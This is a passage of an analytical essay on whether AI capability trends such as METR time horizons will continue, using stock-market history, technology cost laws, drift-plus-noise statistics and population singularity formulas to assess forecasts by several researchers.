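The standard dataset on long-run returns comes from the economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, and starts in 1900. American shares have returned about 6.5% a year after inflation, with dividends reinvested, so an investor's wealth has doubled about every 11 years. Shares in the rest of the world have returned about 4.3% a year, which doubles wealth every 16 or 17 years.

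The setbacks along the way were enormous. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 89% of its value between September 1929 and July 1932 and did not regain its peak until November 1954, though investors who reinvested their dividends recovered years sooner. Japan's Nikkei index peaked at the end of 1989, lost about 80% by 2009, and did not pass that peak until February 2024.

Both stagnations lasted much longer than METR's whole record. But AI time horizons also double much faster, so it may be fairer to measure stagnations in doublings than in years. The stagnation after 1929 lasted 25 years, long enough for a little over two doublings at the American market's growth rate. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double as many times in about eight months. On that scale, eight months without progress in AI would be comparable to the worst stagnation in the American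 market's history, from which the market recovered.

The American market has been unusually successful, though. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann collected share prices from 39 markets for *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999). Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, leaving out dividends, which was the highest rate in any of those markets. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, an investment grows more than 23-fold at the American rate but less than doubles at the median rate. Some markets closed during wars or revolutions, and investors in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949 lost everything.

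The American record suffers from survivorship bias, since people study that market partly because it did so well, and nobody in 1900 could have known that it would. The record may also overstate the returns to expect from shares. Johansen and Sornette mention the theory that its high returns are a reward for the risk of a rare, huge crash that has not happened yet. Until such a crash came, investors would see a long, steady record whether or not the theory was true.

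### Johansen and Sornette's forecast for the Dow

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette argued that share prices, like world population and world output, had grown super-exponentially rather than at the steady compound rate usually assumed, and were heading for a singularity. They used population figures from the year 0 onwards and six share indices, including a version of the Dow extended back to 1790.

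Their basic test was to assume a date $t^*$ for the singularity and plot the logarithm of each series against the logarithm of the time remaining. Hyperbolic growth gives a straight line on such a plot, because

$$\ln x = \ln C - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln(t^* - t)$$

For the share indices, they used the logarithm of the index in place of $x$, which implies even faster growth. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and estimated its date from the fit. The estimate was 2052, plus or minus ten years, from the population data and 2053 from the Dow.

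The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Without the oscillations, the same data gave 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow. The full formula for the Dow also has so many adjustable constants that very different curves fit almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette therefore kept only fits whose constants fell within ranges based mostly on earlier studies of market crashes, which left just five.

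Inflation is a bigger problem, since the indices aren't adjusted for it. American consumer prices were about as high in 1900 as in 1790, then rose roughly twentyfold by 2000. Even if share prices had grown at a constant rate in real terms, inflation alone would have bent the line upwards on a logarithmic chart. Johansen and Sornette report that removing an average inflation rate of 4% makes no qualitative difference. But subtracting a constant rate reduces the slope by the same amount everywhere, so it can't remove a bend.

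They expected the Dow to rise from about 11,000 at the start of 2000 to between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020, and to 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000. It grew by just under 6% a year from 2000 to 2025. The first forecast required growth of less than 7% a year, so it was only three or four years early. The second failed because it relied on growth accelerating to almost 15% a year from 2019.

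The population curve did worse. Its published constants imply roughly 14 billion people in 2026, but there are about 8.3 billion. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had put the population singularity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Johansen and Sornette interpreted the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. The theory is hard to test because both acceleration and slowing count as evidence for it.

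### Moore's law and Wright's law

Technologies may be a better comparison than shares, because AI is a technology. Moore's law is the best-known example, although it has been less steady than its reputation suggests. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years, and in 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's pace was closer to two and a half years. If AI closely followed Moore's law, its doubling time would also lengthen.

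Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts, Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell as workers gained experience with a fixed design. In general form,

$$c = c_1 Q^{-b}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $Q$ is the total number produced so far, $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $b$ is a constant. With $b = 0.32$, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%.

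The two laws often make the same prediction. If total production grows exponentially, so that $Q = Q_0e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes

$$c = c_1 Q_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt}$$

which is a steady exponential fall over time, just as under Moore's law. They come apart when production slows. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too, while under Moore's law they keep falling on schedule. For AI, a version of this question will matter if spending on chips grows as slowly after 2028 as SemiAnalysis expects.

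In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Errors grew with the length of the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so we can't tell from past costs which law is right.

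*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, the standard model for share prices. Each year's percentage change in cost is an average rate plus a random shock. A bad year doesn't change the expected rate of improvement, but later years don't tend to make up the lost progress. Progress can therefore continue at the old rate without ever returning to the old trend line, which is a weaker kind of persistence than many people have in mind when they draw a line through AI data.

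*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier studies and reaches a similar view. Over the long term, most technologies improved at constant yearly rates, and apparent S-curves over short periods did not last. For example, photolithography, which prints circuit patterns onto chips with light, seemed to be levelling off but then kept improving.

Technology trends also suffer from survivorship bias. A technology gets a long cost record only if people keep making it, so those that stalled early tend to be missing. Some that survived got more expensive, as nuclear power plants did in the United States. Even successful trends took growing effort to sustain. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Keeping up Moore's law came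 to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

### Kurzweil, Modis and accelerating technology

Claims that technological progress accelerates are more than a century old. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

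The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known modern version of the claim, the law of accelerating returns. He adds to the idea of stacked S-curves by arguing that each technology helps people build the next, so each curve rises more steeply than the last. Kurzweil extends this exponential pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* argues that he leaves out many technologies that broke the law, though a reply points out that the reviewer names none either.

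The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, defines the "knee" of a curve as the stage where growth starts to look explosive, and says this comes no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis concludes that only about a tenfold increase can follow Kurzweil's knee.

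But an exponential has no knee. On linear axes, it looks flat for most of the chart and explosive near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. METR's time horizons already looked explosive in early 2025, when the longest was about an hour. Applying Modis's rule at that point would have put the ceiling near 10 hours, well below the 27 hours that public models have since reached on METR's newer tasks.

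Modis's other forecasts have had mixed results. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, while admitting that the forecast was only notional. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. But Modis also pointed out that Kurzweil's exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. By any ordinary count, 2025 fell far short. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the S-curves take to level off. That is roughly right, but Kurzweil thereby concedes that the argument depends on the height of the ceiling, which neither of their general laws helps to estimate.

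*Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), also by Nagy and colleagues, provides better evidence for acceleration. They examined six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They statistically rejected a constant growth rate in all six, and the data were consistent with shrinking doubling times. So technology can improve super-exponentially for a century or more.

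It is less clear that this makes future acceleration likely. A series that runs from mechanical calculators to microchips spans several changes of technology, so its upward bend may consist of several separate increases in the growth rate. In 1999 *What Next?*, a survey of research goals in computing, also observed that progress in information technology seemed to be speeding up after a century of doublings, but within two decades Moore's law had slowed.

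### The falling price of AI

Some AI data measure cost, so they can be compared directly with data on other technologies. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fell fastest in mathematics, 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest on game-based puzzles, 7- to 10-fold.

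They also compared this decline with the declines for earlier technologies. The last column below converts their ratios into halving times, assuming "four times faster" means four times as many halvings per year.

| Technology | How many times faster AI's cost falls | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a given benchmark score | – | 3.2 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing power | 6 | 19 months |
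| Lithium batteries | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 15 years |

Their most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 725 times less with another under 18 months later. The price fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. The price of reaching a new level of performance usually falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The average rate stays high because models keep reaching new levels.

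Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a method closer to an official price index and found a fall of only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates how list prices per token (the small chunks of text that models process) vary with capability across the whole market. Buyers who need only a fixed level of performance and always switch to the cheapest option will see a decline closer to Epoch AI's figure. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but had too little data to test Epoch AI's result.

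Zhu's index falls in jumps, as in the stock-market analogy. Half of its fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when several new models came out, and it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. But 19 months of data is too short to show that a steady trend lies behind the jumps. The estimate also depends on the spacing of capability scores, the problem that Lewis raised. Leaving out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely changed the ranking of models, but it removed more than half of the estimated decline under two of Zhu's three methods.

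A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that AI companies run large losses, so investors may be subsidising part of the fall in prices. That part could reverse, whereas better chips and algorithms would remain. Even at face value, the figures favour steady exponential decline. Coarser data suggest that costs fell at about the same rate from late 2021, so the 13-fold rate hasn't obviously increased.

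### What keeps each trend going

Changes in share prices help keep long-run returns positive. Investors hold shares only if they expect to earn more than they would on safe bonds. When they become pessimistic, they sell, which lowers the price and raises the expected return for the next buyers. AI progress has no similar mechanism, because a disappointing model does not make the next one easier to build.

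AI progress depends instead on inputs that are growing extremely fast. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore buys only about 43% more computing power every year, and the rest of the growth comes from spending more. If costs kept growing at that rate for five more years, a training run would cost about 525 times as much. Moore's law also depended on rising inputs, but the number of researchers took more than 40 years to grow 18-fold.

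Share prices also differ from benchmark scores in that they reflect what investors expect to happen later. If investors learn that a shortage of memory chips will hold back a company in 2028, its share price can fall today, whereas a future shortage does not affect a model's score today. Public information about the future is therefore of little use for predicting share prices, which already reflect it, but it can be very useful for predicting AI capability. A slow year for AI with a known and lasting cause, such as a lack of chips, should change a forecast for AI much more than a bad year on the stock market should change a forecast for shares.

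Setbacks in AI also differ from stock market crashes. When the Dow fell by 89%, investors really were poorer. The best time horizon achieved so far can't fall, because old models don't get worse, so a setback in AI can only be a pause or a measurement error. There is also far less data on AI. Johansen and Sornette had about 2,500 monthly values for the Dow, while *Straight lines on graphs*, an essay on AI trends, counts about 20 effective data points for AI and concludes that they are too few to reliably distinguish a break in the trend from noise.

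These differences weaken the analogy but don't make it useless. Exponential trends in technology have often outlasted predictions of their end, and a single disappointing model is weak evidence of a plateau. But if a few slow months are mostly noise, a few fast months may be too. Even longer runs of growth can end badly. American shares returned more than 20% in every year from 1995 to 1999, and investors in them lost money over the following ten years. Treating the speed-up of 2024 as lasting therefore requires a cause, such as reasoning models.

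## Statistical arguments against short-term predictions

A short run of results, such as a few slow months, is weak evidence about the long-run trend if a series' volatility is large compared with its drift. Drift is the average rate of change, and volatility is the size of the random movements around that average. Volatility is large relative to drift for share prices, but much less so for AI time horizons.

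### Drift plus noise

Take the logarithm of the series, and suppose each year adds a constant drift $m$ and an independent random shock with standard deviation $s$. Over $t$ years the trend contributes $mt$. The variances of independent shocks add up to $s^2t$, so the noise has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{t}$. If the shocks are normally distributed, the chance that the series ends higher than it started is

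$$P(\text{rise}) = \Phi\left(\frac{mt}{s\sqrt{t}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{m\sqrt{t}}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table uses a drift of 7% and a volatility of 16% a year, which are roughly right for American shares.

| Period | Chance of a rise | Median value (start = 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 51% | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
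| 1 month | 55% | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.10 |
| 1 year | 67% | 1.07 | 0.78 to 1.47 |
| 10 years | 92% | 2.0 | 0.75 to 5.4 |
| 30 years | 99% | 8.2 | 1.5 to 45 |

The direction of change gets easier to predict over longer periods, because the trend grows with $t$ and the noise only with $\sqrt{t}$. The level gets harder to predict, because the noise still grows. After 30 years a rise is almost certain, but it could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 45-fold. Long-term predictions are therefore safer than short-term ones for the direction and the average growth rate, but not for the level.

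If a trend has annual drift $m$ and annual volatility $s$, its cumulative drift equals one standard deviation of noise after $(s/m)^2$ years. For shares, that takes 5.2 years. An AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months has a drift of 3.3 doublings a year. Its volatility is uncertain, but suppose it is one doubling, so that the horizon typically ends a year about a factor of two above or below what the drift implies. The drift then equals the noise after 33 days. Under this assumption, the time horizon would have a 92% chance of being higher after about two months, compared with ten years for a share index.

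Measured in doublings, eight months without AI progress looked no worse than the American stock market's stagnation after 1929, but after accounting for volatility, those eight months would be as surprising as 39 years without a rise in share prices.

The figure of one doubling is a guess. The gaps between METR's leading models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 suggest slightly less than one, but the earlier table of model pairs has only three such gaps.

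### When the drift is also uncertain

So far the drift has been a known number, whereas real forecasters have to estimate it from a limited history. Farmer and Lafond worked out what this costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*. Write $y_0$ for the latest value of the logarithm, and suppose there are $n$ years of data. The estimated drift is the average yearly change. The values in the middle cancel out:

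$$\hat{m} = \frac{y_0 - y_{-n}}{n}$$

Only the first and last points matter, so a bad measurement of the latest model goes straight into the estimate. The forecast for $t$ years ahead is $y_0 + \hat{m}t$, and its error is

$$t(m - \hat{m}) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \eta_i$$

where the $\eta_i$ are the future shocks. The estimate $\hat{m}$ has variance $s^2/n$, so the first term has variance $s^2t^2/n$. The future shocks add $s^2t$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

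$$s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{n}\right)$$

Future shocks are the larger source of error until the forecast horizon $t$ equals the length of the data $n$. Beyond that, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source.

Growth in time horizons sped up about two and a half years ago. With that much data and a volatility of one doubling, a three-year forecast has a standard error of 2.6 doublings, or a factor of six in either direction. The date at which the horizon reaches a given length is much easier to forecast, because at 3.3 doublings a year the same error is only about nine months.

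Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies as if from past dates. They fitted the drift to the five yearly changes before each date and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent. Forecasts of up to 11 years had no significant bias, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Accuracy improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested, as it should if drifts are stable.

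The test makes trends look more reliable than they would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their full records did not show clear improvement. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to drop, because those records were not yet complete.

They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger random movements. Extending their two fitted relations to AI's rate of improvement gives a volatility of 1.3 or 2.6 doublings a year. This extrapolates far beyond their data, and they studied costs rather than capabilities, but it is a reason not to assume that AI's volatility is below one doubling a year. At 2.6, the trend would take seven months to become as large as the noise.

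### Whether deviations from the trend last

Suppose the trend line passes through 5 hours today, the horizon doubles every four months, and a new model reaches 10 hours. If deviations from the trend fade, the horizon returns to the line and reaches 40 hours in a year. That is two doublings from 10 hours, so the measured doubling time would lengthen to six months even though the trend had not slowed. If deviations persist, progress continues from the new level and the horizon reaches 80 hours in a year.

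Farmer and Lafond report that their model, which assumes that shocks persist, forecasts better than a fixed trend line with temporary deviations, especially over short periods. To explain the doubled squared errors, they let part of each shock carry over into the following year. Their best-fitting value implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next, so a surprisingly good year would suggest another above-average one. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, since averaging prices over a year creates such a correlation by itself.

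AI data contain both kinds of deviation. The gain from a better training method persists because developers keep the method and build on it, while the effect of a lucky measurement fades because it doesn't help anyone build the next model. A surprising result should therefore move a forecast more when the lasting kind of deviation is the larger one.

### Noise in the time horizon

AI progress comes in a few large releases. If the horizon doubles every four months and a record-setting model appears every four months, the record stays flat for four months and then doubles. A forecast for 31 December can miss by a factor of two if a company releases its model on 10 January instead of 20 December.

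Measurement error can be larger still. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic success curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

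The revised estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, should have raised expectations by only about 13%, even though it looked like a large jump. Adding 2.5 months of growth at a 3.6-month doubling time to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives an expected horizon of 8.6 hours. Measurement error in the starting point and random variation in progress make that uncertain by about 0.7 doublings. METR's estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 doublings if its interval is treated as symmetrical in doublings, which is a simplification. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a best estimate of just under 10 hours.

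### Greenblatt's two revisions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought very fast progress that year was plausible, perhaps with 8-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt then lowered his estimate of the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected time horizons to double around every 170 days for the next two years. That forecast was too slow, as METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

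One reader asked whether the revision made too much of a single model. Greenblatt replied, on Redwood Research's blog, that it rested mostly on the year as a whole and that GPT-5 was just the occasion for writing it up. In 2026 Greenblatt reversed it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the same probability at just under 30%. (SWE is software engineering.)

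Greenblatt's revisions from 25% to 15% and then to nearly 30% may be consistent updating rather than overreaction. A consistent forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction, since otherwise the revision should happen now. Successive revisions are therefore uncorrelated, and their squares add up on average to the variance of the final outcome, which is $p(1-p)$ for an event with probability $p$. With $p = 0.25$, the expected sum is 0.19 for the whole period up to 2029. Greenblatt's two revisions contribute $0.10^2 + 0.15^2$, or about 0.03, which is well below that total.

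### METR staff and Cotra on the end of 2026

In late 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, about a dozen METR employees answered an informal poll on the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. Those answers imply a median of about 22 hours, with a standard deviation of about one doubling. The employees also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable number at all. One reader objected that the forecast was far above trend, which was true relative to the old trend of doubling every 7 months.

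The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra (2026) had set the January forecast a little higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. After Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. Cotra based this guess on both the measured horizon and other evidence of what AI could do. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

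Cotra's forecast does worse on the same check. Its 60% range of 15 to 40 hours implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, which squares to an allowance of 0.71 for the whole year. The revision from 24 hours to 100 is 2.1 doublings, or 4.2 when squared. That is six times the year's allowance in seven weeks, so either the January range was too narrow or the March revision was too large.

METR's November figure of 27 hours favours the second explanation, since it is close to both the staff poll and the January forecast, and just over a quarter of the March guess. But it comes from METR's new tasks, which may give shorter horizons. Extending Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the original scale at one doubling every 3.6 months gives about 65 hours at the end of 2026. Against that figure, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7 and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 1.5.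 Which forecast was better therefore depends on the scale used, and METR's staff were right to worry about having a comparable number.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

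The largest errors were in mathematics. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. They reached 94% by September.

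Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours seemed on track. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or total output.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also, misleadingly, thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. A steadily improving model takes about as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise much sooner than expected.

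The drift model explains why the first mistake was easy to make. Doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months differ by 1.6 doublings a year. If volatility is one doubling, that difference takes about a year and a half to reach two standard deviations. The difference between growth at the faster rate and a complete stop reaches the same threshold in only about four months. Short-term data can therefore reveal a stall long before they can show which of two growth rates is right.

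### Misses in one direction

If noise caused these misses, forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low, but Todd's record of the past 18 months looks one-sided. However, many of these misses have a common cause, because a single speed-up in AI raises results on every benchmark. Twenty forecasts that are all too low for the same year may therefore amount to little more than one observation.

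Scoring forecasts before their deadline also finds underestimates first, because a record can only go up. By October, a record may already have passed a forecast for December, but it can't yet have fallen short of one. A forecast of 32% is still far too low when the score is 94%, but early scoring makes the overall pattern look more one-sided than it will be at the deadline. The same applies to *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026), which scored ten forecasts in August and found progress 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a bit ahead, and video and practical organising were roughly on track.

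Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were too high and others were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
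| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Cotra, who came third out of the 421, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. Other forecasters overestimated progress more consistently. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

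Noise explains this pattern poorly, because all the forecasters of the past two years faced the same results, and the direction of their errors depended largely on what they had assumed about the trend. Those who expected a return to the old growth rate were too low, while the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumed strong acceleration, was too high, as one would expect if the true drift lay between the two. Waiting for the noise to average out wouldn't have helped either group, but correcting his estimate of the drift did help Todd, whose forecasts improved after the end of 2025.

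### Forecasts that no result can count against

The statistical argument is easy to abuse. People can dismiss every disappointing model, or every impressive one, as noise and keep their long-term forecasts unchanged. But a decade is made up of single years, so if no single year could count for or against a trend, the decade couldn't either.

In the drift model each period counts for a little. A flat year for shares shifts the odds between a drift of 7% and a drift of zero by a factor of only

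$$\exp\left(\frac{m^2}{2s^2}\right) \approx 1.1$$

Ten flat years shift the odds by a factor of 2.6, and thirty shift them by a factor of about 18. It is reasonable to be patient with one bad year, but a forecaster has to multiply the small yearly shifts together instead of starting afresh each year.

Some forecasters repeatedly postpone their deadlines, which is a reason to doubt their short-term predictions. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a reader complains that Elon Musk has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015. If each promise had an even chance of coming true, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. The reader also objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same estimate 20 months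 later. That is much weaker evidence, since one postponement is well within the uncertainty of such a forecast.

Intermediate predictions solve most of this. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells out what that would mean in practice, so that people can check it. Greenblatt also found a way to check a disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about super-exponential growth. The question was whether such growth would bring the average doubling time down from 170 days to 85 before models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt thought this 10–15% likely and estimated that Kokotajlo would say about 35%. The current doubling time is about 110 days,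 which is between 170 and the 85 that Kokotajlo's side needs.

### Results that should change a long-term forecast

The size of a revision should depend on how much better one trend predicted the result than another did. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to three possibilities for the next year: the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it returns to doubling every 7 months, or it stops growing. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026, the volatility is one doubling, and the set of tasks stays the same, the odds a year later should be as follows.

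| Best horizon in November 2027 | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | under 1% | 19% | 81% |
| 89 hours | 18% | 67% | 15% |
| 155 hours | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| 272 hours | 79% | 21% | under 1% |

A flat year would almost rule out the current, faster trend, but it would leave a reasonable chance that the older 7-month trend still held and the result was bad luck. A result exactly on the 7-month trend would still leave almost a one-in-five chance of the faster one. These figures also assume that the horizon is the only new information. News that a chip shortage or a failed training method had caused the slow year would justify a larger revision, because it would also be evidence about the following years.

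A change in how progress is measured should move a forecast less than new progress does. In three months, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of its reasons was a switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which re-estimated the time horizons of many of the same models using more tasks. Better measurements of old models can justify changing an estimate of the trend, but forecasters shouldn't count them as another year of progress.

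Success on one kind of task also carries over only partly to others. After finding that AI had outpaced several predictions, Cotra decided not to automatically raise the odds of more extreme milestones, because the tasks used in the predictions had to be easy to specify, which probably also made them easier for AI.

To distinguish a time horizon of 89 hours from one of 272 hours, METR will need many tasks that take people weeks. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find experienced programmers willing to do it.

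## Whether the world economy has grown super-exponentially

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, while estimates of world output go back to the beginnings of farming. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts inflation-adjusted gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output therefore doubled about every 1,300 years before 1820 and about every 30 years afterwards.

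Before 1800, most of this growth was population growth. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which technology improved and population rose while living standards hardly changed, followed by a dramatic rise in consumption per person. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1900, doubling about every 35 years. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* also treats growth since 1900 as roughly constant.

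The same history can look super-exponential, exponential or S-shaped, depending on where the chart begins. On a logarithmic axis, world output since 10,000 BCE curves sharply upwards, while American output per person since 1900 is close to a straight line. World output since 1950 bends slightly downwards, because growth slowed from almost 5% a year until 1973 to 3–4% a year since. World population since 1960 bends downwards more clearly. A chart that begins in 1900 leaves out the largest change in growth on record, but one that begins in 10,000 BCE relies on figures for periods when hardly anyone counted people or goods.

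### Von Foerster's formula for world population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species, because the animals compete for food and space. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. The three fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got

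$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the year. This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon$ of about 1, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. Each doubling then takes about half the time left before the singularity. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling should have taken about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that by the end of 2025 the population would have been doubling every six months.

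The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. Its singularity falls in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the warning was serious. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls from conversations with von Foerster that he wanted people to limit population growth themselves before the planet's finite resources did.

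| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
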